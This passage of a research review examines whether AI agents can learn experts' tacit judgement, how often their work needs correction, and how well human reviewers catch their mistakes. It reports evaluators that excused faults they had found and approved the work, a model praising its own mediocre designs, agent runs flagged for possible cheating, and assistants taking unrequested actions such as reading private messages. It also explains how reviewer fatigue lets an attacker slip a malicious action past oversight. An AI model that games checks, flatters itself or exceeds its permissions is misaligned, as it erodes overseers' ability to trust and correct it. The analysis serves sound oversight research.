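Imitation did worst, so giving a model an expert's finished work to imitate can be less effective than scoring the model's own attempts. Rubrics that a model derived from reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics, which suggests that experts who supply good answers don't also have to write rubrics. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the model wrote the reference answers too, and the rubrics it based on them did about as well as physicians' rubrics for two of the three models tested.

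These results weaken the claim that only a person can supply a standard, at least in medicine. But medicine has an enormous written literature, so the models may have learned its standards from text. A team's unwritten view of good code would be harder to learn that way. Physicians also wrote the rubrics used for the final scores, so these experiments relied on human experts to tell whether the training had worked.

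Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, show how developers might stretch a small amount of expert time. The researchers, who work for the investment company Vanguard, wanted to train a model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds the right documents. Their method has four steps:

1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten questions and explain each grade.
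2. The researchers turn the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the question's meaning.
3. They check that a judge model using the rubric agrees with expert grades that they had set aside.
4. They train the model on the judge's scores, combined with an automatic measure of what the search finds.

The grades need several levels because the training method compares each attempt with the others in a group and learns from the differences. With pass-or-fail grades, if each of G attempts passes with probability p, the chance that all get the same grade is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a hard question that the model gets right 10% of the time, eight attempts will all get the same grade 43% of the time. In those cases the model learns nothing, although some failures may have been much closer to correct than others.

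In the experiment, 44% of groups contained differences in score with the combined measure, compared with 6.5% with pass-or-fail scoring. Search results improved by up to 6% or 6.7%, depending on the metric. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the experts' judgement, because the automatic part of the score also gave partial credit. It also didn't test knowledge specific to finance, because it used a public collection of general questions.

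Rubrics can also help where automatic checks exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which training on rubric scores and automatic checks together beat training on either alone. For code, tests could check whether a change works, and a rubric could assess whether other people can maintain it.

### An engineer's taste in design

In 2026, the Anthropic engineer who built the application harness with a planner, a generator and an evaluator also used a generator and an evaluator to make web pages look better. On its own, Claude produced pages that worked but looked bland, and it praised its own mediocre designs.

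The engineer replaced the question of whether a design was beautiful with four criteria:

- Design quality: whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices or relies on templates and habits typical of AI, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: whether spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of type are technically sound.
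- Functionality: whether people can find what they need and complete a task without guessing.

He gave more weight to design quality and originality, because Claude was already good at the other two criteria. He then showed the evaluator example designs with a detailed breakdown of their scores, so that its judgement would match his preferences. The evaluator scored each page and wrote a critique for the generator. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours.

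The first nine rounds on a website for a Dutch art museum produced a polished but fairly predictable dark-themed page. In the tenth, the generator replaced it with a three-dimensional room that had paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries. The engineer had not seen such a leap from a single attempt.

The criteria also had effects he hadn't intended. The phrase "museum quality" made designs resemble one another. Even before the evaluator had given any feedback, the first round was better than a page made without the criteria, so telling the generator the preferences accounted for some of the improvement.

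For the application builder, the engineer adapted these criteria and added another kind of correction. Early versions of the evaluator would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor and approve the work. They also tested only the obvious features. The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from his, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds he found its grading reasonable, though it still missed awkward interactions, small layout problems and bugs in features that were harder to reach.

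### Did the engineer's taste transfer?

Some of the engineer's taste did transfer to the evaluator. Once it had his criteria and examples, he didn't have to judge every round, and he thought the later designs were generally better. This counts against the view that nobody can convey taste to a model.

The process as he ran it also needed him, because someone had to notice when the evaluator was wrong. He did this by comparing its verdicts with his own reactions. He probably couldn't have written the final instructions at the start, because he learned what to include from the evaluator's mistakes. People often teach each other this way too. The teacher can't state the whole skill in advance but can say what is wrong with a particular attempt.

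So in this case, a person transferred some judgement to an agent and did most of their work during development. This supports involving people in building agents much more than it supports having them approve every run.

It is harder to say how much tacit knowledge was transferred to the evaluator. A dislike of purple gradients is easy to state once someone thinks of it. The model also had to be corrected for excusing faults it had already found, but a better model might not need that correction. The evaluator may still have lacked the most tacit part of his taste, since he regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one, even though the scores generally rose.

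None of this changed Claude's weights. The engineer's preferences remained in instructions and examples, so another model could use them immediately, but they were limited to what words and a few scored samples could convey. Training on thousands of his choices might capture finer distinctions, but it would take far more of his time.

A proper test would use designs left out of the tuning. The engineer and the evaluator would rank them separately, and the engineer would rank them again a month later. The researchers would then compare how closely the evaluator matched his first ranking with how closely his second ranking did. They could also test a newer model without the special instructions. If it agreed with him as well as the evaluator did, the tuning would have been another temporary workaround. Otherwise, the instructions would contain something about his taste that general training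 hadn't supplied.

### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a basic limit on learning from what experts do. Any finite set of observations fits many different accounts of how the expert thinks. Suppose an engineer rejects ten changes, all of which are over 400 lines long and affect the payment system. An agent that studies these decisions can't tell whether the engineer objects to long changes, is strict about payments, or saw some other fault that all ten shared. If the engineer is strict about payments but the agent concludes that length was the problem, its explanation will fit all ten decisions, but it could approve a short payment change that the engineer would reject.

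More examples help if they distinguish between the explanations, and the agent could ask the engineer about a short payment change instead of waiting for one. But the engineer's answer may be unreliable, for the reason Polanyi gave. People who learn by watching face the same problem and usually manage, partly because they share a lot of background with the person they are watching. The text used to train language models covers a lot of that background, which should make some explanations more plausible than others, but it covers much less of what is specific to one workplace.

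Weber and Taneja, whose company builds such a system, limit their method to text interactions. In a small pilot, they turned an expert's materials into explicit descriptions of method and style. With these descriptions, the average score of a model's answers rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1. Another model scored the answers on 40 to 60 prompts, and the pilot included no tests of statistical significance. The score mainly measures whether answers fit the descriptions, so it can't show whether the descriptions correctly explain the expert's decisions.

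### Context that takes time to build

Edward Yang, a software engineer, argues in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* that context will become the bottleneck. Someone who asks for a command-line calculator may want only a short script, but if they plan to release it to the public, leaving out automated tests would be negligent. A larger program might also need crash reports. A senior engineer works out which situation applies without being told.

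Yang points out that even an expert hired to lead a large project starts by reading code and documents, talking to colleagues, watching how people handle emergencies and doing some small tasks. Someone could write all the context this provides into an agent's prompt, but they would have to do so again for each project. The agent could also gather it by asking people. Or it could keep learning on the job, but it would still have to wait for events such as a feature release to learn from them.

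He therefore expects a sharp change once a task needs more context than the harness can provide during the task, and doubts that METR's time horizons will keep following their trend. The horizons have continued to lengthen, but METR's tasks are self-contained, so they can't show whether he is right. A better test is how often maintainers reject agents' changes to real projects.

If Yang is right, people remain important to agents mainly as sources of information, which is a different job from approving their work. Yang doesn't discuss one advantage agents have over human engineers, which is that a company can give one agent's record of a failed release to every copy of that agent. An engineer can't transfer the experience to colleagues in this way. Sharing records would help most with lessons that apply across projects. It wouldn't shorten the wait for the results of a new release, and businesses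 may refuse to share their records with one another.

Some standards also change after an agent has learned them. A team that once admired compact code may decide after a serious outage that every function must be easy to read. An agent that learned from the team's older code would then have the wrong standard. Such standards are collective knowledge in Collins's sense, and an agent can keep up with them only if it continues to receive people's current decisions, through further training or through its notes.

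That supply could shrink as people rely on AI. In the customer-support study, the best workers followed the assistant's suggestions more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if these workers contribute fewer solutions of their own, later models may be worse at solving new problems. They ask whether companies should pay workers for the examples that train the models.

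## How often does an agent's work still need a person to correct it?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working alone inside the company failed about a fifth of the time at monitoring training runs and three quarters of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. There is no single rate at which people have to step in, because it depends on the work and on who decides whether it is good enough.

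The correction rates are also evidence about whether some tacit expert knowledge can never be trained into a model. If so, agents should keep failing at the work that needs it while they improve at everything else.

### What counts as success

Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. An agent succeeds at a task if its result passes an automatic check, but several people review the runs in which it may have cheated and correct the scores. METR normally runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs for this review.

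OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. A task counts only if the agent finishes it without help. The rate applies to tasks that researchers chose to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes. Researchers probably keep back tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the rate for all their work would be lower. As agents improve, researchers may hand over harder tasks, which would make progress look slower than it is.

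Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often evaluators consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time reached that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

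| Measure | Work | What counts as success | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | Mostly self-contained software tasks | The result passes an automatic check | About 1 hour, March 2025 | Up to 27 hours, November 2026 |
| OpenAI's internal tasks | Delegated research tasks of two to four hours | The agent finishes without help | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
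| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | The result is at least as good as a professional's | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |

All three are improving quickly. On the second and third, though, the best agents still fall short more often than they succeed.

### Twenty-seven hours or twelve minutes

Agents can do half of METR's 27-hour tasks but fewer than half of OpenAI's three-hour ones. A possible explanation is Naam's (2026) argument, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks like METR's badly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam compared 80% horizons, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's results from models' scores on a general capabilities index gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of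 about 12 and nine minutes. Comparing estimates for the same models reduced the ratios to 33 and 41.

The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, so the exact ratios don't deserve much weight. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and it has several possible explanations.

An hour of work means something different in each measure. METR times people who are new to the task, which it says probably overestimates how long an expert would need. A researcher who knows the project might finish the same work in a fraction of the time. Work that takes a researcher an hour may therefore be harder for an agent than a task METR rates at an hour.

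Some of the delegated tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam's post discusses. If nobody could do 15% of them as requested, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. This could make an 80% horizon much shorter for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability.

Real work is also messier than test tasks, and METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

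OpenAI's agents complete almost half of tasks that take two to four hours, but they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of around 12 minutes. Their 80% horizon is therefore at most a tenth of their 50% horizon, while in METR's original data it was a sixth to a quarter. This suggests that task length is a weaker guide to failure at OpenAI, and that a fair number of short tasks fail for some other reason, such as a vague request or an unfamiliar system. An agent that can work for longer wouldn't necessarily avoid those failures.

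### Code that passes its tests

In programming, researchers can ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept an agent's code, which is a more direct way to find out what automatic checks miss. METR ran two studies of this kind.

The first, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. METR estimated that a person would need to work on code that passed for another 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take to do the whole task.

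The second, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so an agent with 34% approval would get 50%. Even after this adjustment, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Their scores with maintainers also seemed to improve more slowly than their test scores, by nearly ten points a year, but METR considered this result only suggestive.

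Maintainers in the second study gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: they didn't do what they were meant to, they broke other code, or their quality was poor. The first study recorded more detailed faults, not all of which point to tacit knowledge.

| Fault | Most likely kind of gap |
|---|---|
| The code does not solve the problem | Plain error |
| The code breaks something else | Plain error, or missing local context if nothing in the project shows the connection |
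| Formatting breaks the project's rules | Plain error, since the rules exist and a program can check them |
| Tests or documentation are missing | Plain error if the project asks for them in writing, otherwise an unwritten standard |
| The code works but is clumsy or hard to maintain | Mostly unwritten standards, sometimes missing local context |

Only the last row and part of the one above it fit the argument that experts apply standards they haven't written down. Neither study separated missing context from poor judgement. A maintainer who rejects a clumsy change may be applying a sense of good design, or may remember that the team ruled out that approach in an earlier discussion. Giving half the agents the project's old discussions would help distinguish missing context from poor judgement.

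These studies probably understate how well current agents perform. The newest agents in the second study date from 2025, and they couldn't revise their work after a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR didn't take the results as evidence of a fundamental limit, and thought better instructions might help. The studies are still good evidence that passing tests is a lower standard than being acceptable, which matters to anyone who treats benchmark scores as a measure of finished work.

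Maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had already accepted, which suggests that their unwritten standards depend partly on who is reviewing. An agent can't be expected to meet those standards more consistently than people do.

### Does consistency keep up with average success?

OpenAI's 46% average doesn't show whether agents fail at the same tasks every time or fail unpredictably. If the same tasks fail every time, people could do those themselves, but unpredictable failures would mean checking everything.

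The evidence is mixed on whether agents' reliability is keeping up with their capability. Rabanser and colleagues found that it lagged well behind. But the lengths of the tasks that agents complete 50% and 80% of the time (their 50% and 80% horizons) have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher success levels. This is weaker evidence of improving consistency than it looks, because an 80% horizon also gets longer when an agent becomes able to do more tasks.

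Repeated attempts at the same tasks are a better test. In *SWE Atlas*, moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in Claude Code raised average success by 7.0 points and success in all three attempts by 6.3 points, so consistency improved almost as much as average success. This is only one upgrade, though, and three attempts are too few to show whether an agent is consistent enough to handle thousands of refunds.

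These findings may not conflict. As models improve, many tasks seem to go from impossible to sometimes possible to routine, so agents should eventually become consistent on a fixed set of tasks. But people tend to give better agents harder work, so a company could see its agents improve every few months and still have to correct about the same share of their work.

### What the tests leave out

METR can calculate a time horizon only from tasks with answers it can check. Such tasks are also the easiest to train models on, so the tests concentrate on the kind of work where agents should improve fastest. Epoch AI, a research group, found that a recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

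METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

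Having models grade agents' work would make it much cheaper to measure how often that work needs correction. But *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026) reports an experiment in which models tended to overrate solutions from systems at least as capable as themselves. If researchers kept using the same grader, this bias could exaggerate the progress of newer models.

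Long tasks are hard to measure even when a program can check the answer. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of skilled work. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

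*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how uncertain the older figures were. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January prediction. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. METR changed the tasks, and the February estimate could have been far off, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed.

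The rate of improvement seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 27-hour horizon into anything from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its own modelling, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

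Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looks on the chart, and the recent growth harder.

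### Is tacit knowledge what agents are missing?

You can't tell from a gap between agents and experts what causes it. In OpenAI's results, agents did much better at monitoring a training run than at writing serving code, whose speed and correctness a program can test. One might expect the opposite if the main obstacle were tacit knowledge, which people can't put into words, because monitoring takes some feel for when something looks wrong. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the failures as stumbling on core software engineering. The serving code may be very hard to write, or it may depend on details of OpenAI's systems that nobody included in the request. Monitoring may also be more routine than it sounds. None of these explanations requires tacit knowledge.

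The Remote Labor Index results are harder to reconcile with a permanent barrier. The projects include design and other creative work, and evaluators compare each result with a professional's, so an agent can't succeed just by passing a program's tests. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which is very fast. But I hesitate to read all of this as progress in taste, because many failures in 2025 were basic, including damaged files and missing parts, and fixing those would raise the score without any improvement in judgement. The projects that agents still fail may depend more on judgement. Agents are also given a brief and the necessary files, so the index leaves out the conversations in which a freelancer finds out what a client really wants.

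Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people mistake AI being worse at some tasks for AI not improving at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, because training still works on them but takes longer, and because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. He acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

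The measurements so far suggest that agents' lack of tacit knowledge is more likely to delay their progress than to stop it. Agents have improved at nearly every task that researchers have measured repeatedly, including METR's test-design task, where experts judge the result. But there is the least evidence about work where tacit knowledge should matter most, such as designing something whose faults take years to appear. Agents could be improving at that work quickly or hardly at all, and a benchmark that must produce a score within weeks would not show which.

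## Does a human in the loop make agents more reliable?

Agents still get a fair share of real work wrong, so companies often ask a person to check what they do. This helps only if the person notices the mistakes. In recent trials, people missed many of them, especially when they had to approve one action after another. People seem more useful when they define the task or correct work they understand well.

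### Five points at which a person can step in

Take the shop whose refund agent has to remember that one school gets 90 days to return goods. Its staff could intervene at any of these points:

| Point | What a person does | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and tests | States the 90-day rule and writes test cases for it | Knowledge the person can express in words or examples |
| Records of trial runs | Reads how the agent handled a complaint and says what was wrong | Tacit knowledge, because people can react to a case without having a rule for it |
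| A single action | Allows or refuses one refund | Usually only permission |
| Finished work | Corrects the agent's reply before a customer sees it | Tacit knowledge, if the agent can learn from the correction |
| A run in progress | Stops the agent | Protection from further harm, plus knowledge if the person explains what went wrong |

An agent can learn much more from a correction than from an approval, because approving a refund doesn't tell the agent why the refund was acceptable. The engineer who tuned Anthropic's design evaluator worked mainly by correcting its judgements.

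Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for permission. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people probably also read them more carefully. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most common reason for interrupting a run, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

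A better specification can't replace all later review, because people sometimes work out what they want only when they see a result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. The participants' idea of a correct result was often subjective and changed during the task. The researchers therefore expect people to keep reviewing agents' work even as models improve.

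### The price of attention

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and 20 of them would do harm. An attentive reviewer who catches 80% of those misses four, while one who approves by habit and catches 30% misses 14.

Attention takes time. The table assumes 30 seconds for a careful check and five seconds for a habitual one.

| What the reviewer does | Harmful actions missed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 1,000 carefully | 4 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
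| Approves all 1,000 by habit | 14 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Carefully checks the 100 that software rates riskiest | About 6 | 50 minutes |

The last row assumes that the riskiest 100 actions include 18 of the 20 harmful ones. The reviewer never sees the other two and misses about four of the 18. Checking every action carefully would be slightly safer, but few people could keep it up for eight hours. With these figures, careful review of a selection catches more harmful actions than habitual review of everything, provided the selection includes at least eight of the 20.

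Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer made no mistakes for the first 50 checks, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further check, down to a minimum of 20%. On a set of 125 actions, reviewing everything let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while reviewing the riskiest 72% let 22% through. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. These results follow from the assumed rate of tiring, which Turan did not measure in people.

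Even a perfect check may not be worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which each look-up takes three minutes, nine look-ups cover a whole draft, and an error that escapes wastes ten hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. If 2% do, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves only 12 on average.

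A partial check could still save more time than it takes. The reviewer in the test caught 32% of the faulty drafts with a single look-up. At a 2% error rate, that check takes three minutes and saves nearly four. This reviewer was an AI model, and people may be better or worse at choosing what to look up.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

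When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

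In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People can fail by overruling good advice or through automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and far more experiments, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the studies also differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. AI agents found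 and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

If these averages apply to agents, giving a person the final say will tend to lower accuracy as agents become better at the task than their reviewers. But most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis tested choices between fixed options, not whether a person could stop an agent from deleting a database. A reviewer who makes average results slightly worse could still be worthwhile if they prevent a rare disaster.

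### Trials of people checking agents

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the overall rate, a reviewer would miss about 17 of the 20 harmful actions in the earlier example, so 30% was a generous assumption for a reviewer acting out of habit.

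An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made this reviewer the default for many Claude Code users, so the company has an interest in the comparison. The testers also had less to lose than usual, because they weren't working on their own projects. The gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it, but an engineer guarding a live database might block far more than 13.6% of such commands.

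In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions on everyday tasks. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the task required.

| Method | Unrequested actions that went ahead | Permission requests | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
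| The person decides on every action | 40% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 46% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance | 60% | 11 | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, who then approved nearly half of them. So asking people about fewer, riskier actions didn't improve their decisions here. The argument about fatigue may still hold, because 18 actions are probably too few to tire anyone. People who set rules mostly chose "ask me", which postponed the decision. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it offered.

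People have more to examine when they review finished work, but they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

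Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants rated their own skill, and only seven called themselves advanced.

Reviewers may also relax quickly after a warning. Programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

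People also miss errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a scientific paper. So when people do poorly at checking agents, part of the reason is that reviewing is hard.

Better displays may not fix this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a trial with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer than with the old display (g = 0.85). The trial was too small for precise estimates, but a display that raises reviewers' confidence without improving their accuracy could do harm.

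Permission requests often leave out what people need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that people trust the agent. Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time.

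### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these failures are built into how agents work. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Its user has to judge each step as an expert would while also doing their own work. Most steps are fine, so people learn to approve them quickly, and then struggle to switch to careful thought when a dangerous one arrives.

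In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators who hand routine work to a machine over time lose the practice they need to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening to people who use agents. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train models on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries will make later reviewers less careful.

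They propose remedies for both developers and the companies that use agents:

- Ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Group related changes for review, and let software check whatever doesn't need judgement.
- Plant known errors in the agent's work to find out whether reviewers still catch them.
- Schedule breaks, move people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI.
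- Choose reviewers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving the work.

Anthropic's testers refused less often as a session went on, which supports the claim about fatigue. The evidence for lasting skill loss is weaker, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from people's own accounts. There is also some evidence against skill loss. The customer-support workers described earlier kept some of their gains when their AI assistant was unavailable, though they were handling conversations themselves rather than approving an agent's work.

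Experienced users of Claude Code also keep paying attention to what it does. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to watching for trouble. That is plausible, though 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and the data don't show how many problems users missed.

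Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. They accept that better tools would help, but say that no display can make up for a reviewer's exhausting schedule or ignorance of the subject. However, each of their remedies uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and they don't test how well the remedies work together on agents.

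### Using up the supply of experts

Skill loss matters more if the argument about tacit knowledge is right. If agents do the work through which engineers learn to recognise a bad design, fewer people will develop that skill, and the companies that depend most on expert judgement could have fewer experts to write specifications, grade training examples or notice hidden defects.

The results from Dissanayake and colleagues fit this worry, because programming skill predicted who fixed the defects and experience with agents did not. The results don't show that supervising agents reduces that skill. In the group's earlier interviews, one participant said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but nobody measured the change.

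How serious this becomes depends partly on timing. Training a new generation of experts takes decades, while agents are improving within months. A shortage of future experts may do little harm to reliability if models learn most of this judgement from today's experts. But if models learn it slowly, or standards keep changing, companies will still need people who have practised. Existing experts could also lose some of their skill within a few years, well before anyone has to replace them.

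Companies could keep some work for people, particularly trainees, even when an agent could do it faster. This would be a form of insurance, but each company has an incentive to let other companies pay for the training and then hire the experts.

### Autonomy in stages

A company can reduce its oversight of an agent as the agent proves reliable. Weber and Taneja propose doing this separately for each skill. Their "Digital Apprentice" starts by only observing. It then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, next prepares actions that a person must approve, and finally acts alone while software monitors it.

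Promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the company has a reliable automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion, but demotion is automatic if quality falls.

One condition needs adjusting. Taken literally, an agent that has never needed a correction can't be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall.

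A more serious problem is that corrections also become rarer when the reviewer stops paying attention. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors corrects 8% of the outputs. If the reviewer tires and catches only 30%, the correction rate drops to 3%. The agent seems to have improved a good deal, though its error rate is still 10%, and it would be given more freedom if the rule required a correction rate below 5%.

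Weber and Taneja recognise this risk and recommend planting known errors. If the reviewer catches 30% of the planted errors, the company can divide the 3% correction rate by 0.3 to estimate the true error rate at 10%. The estimate would be rough with only 20 planted errors, since a reviewer who catches six could plausibly have a true catch rate between 12% and 54%. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Weber and Taneja's pilot didn't test whether promoting agents this way is safe.

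### Agents that ask, and software that reviews

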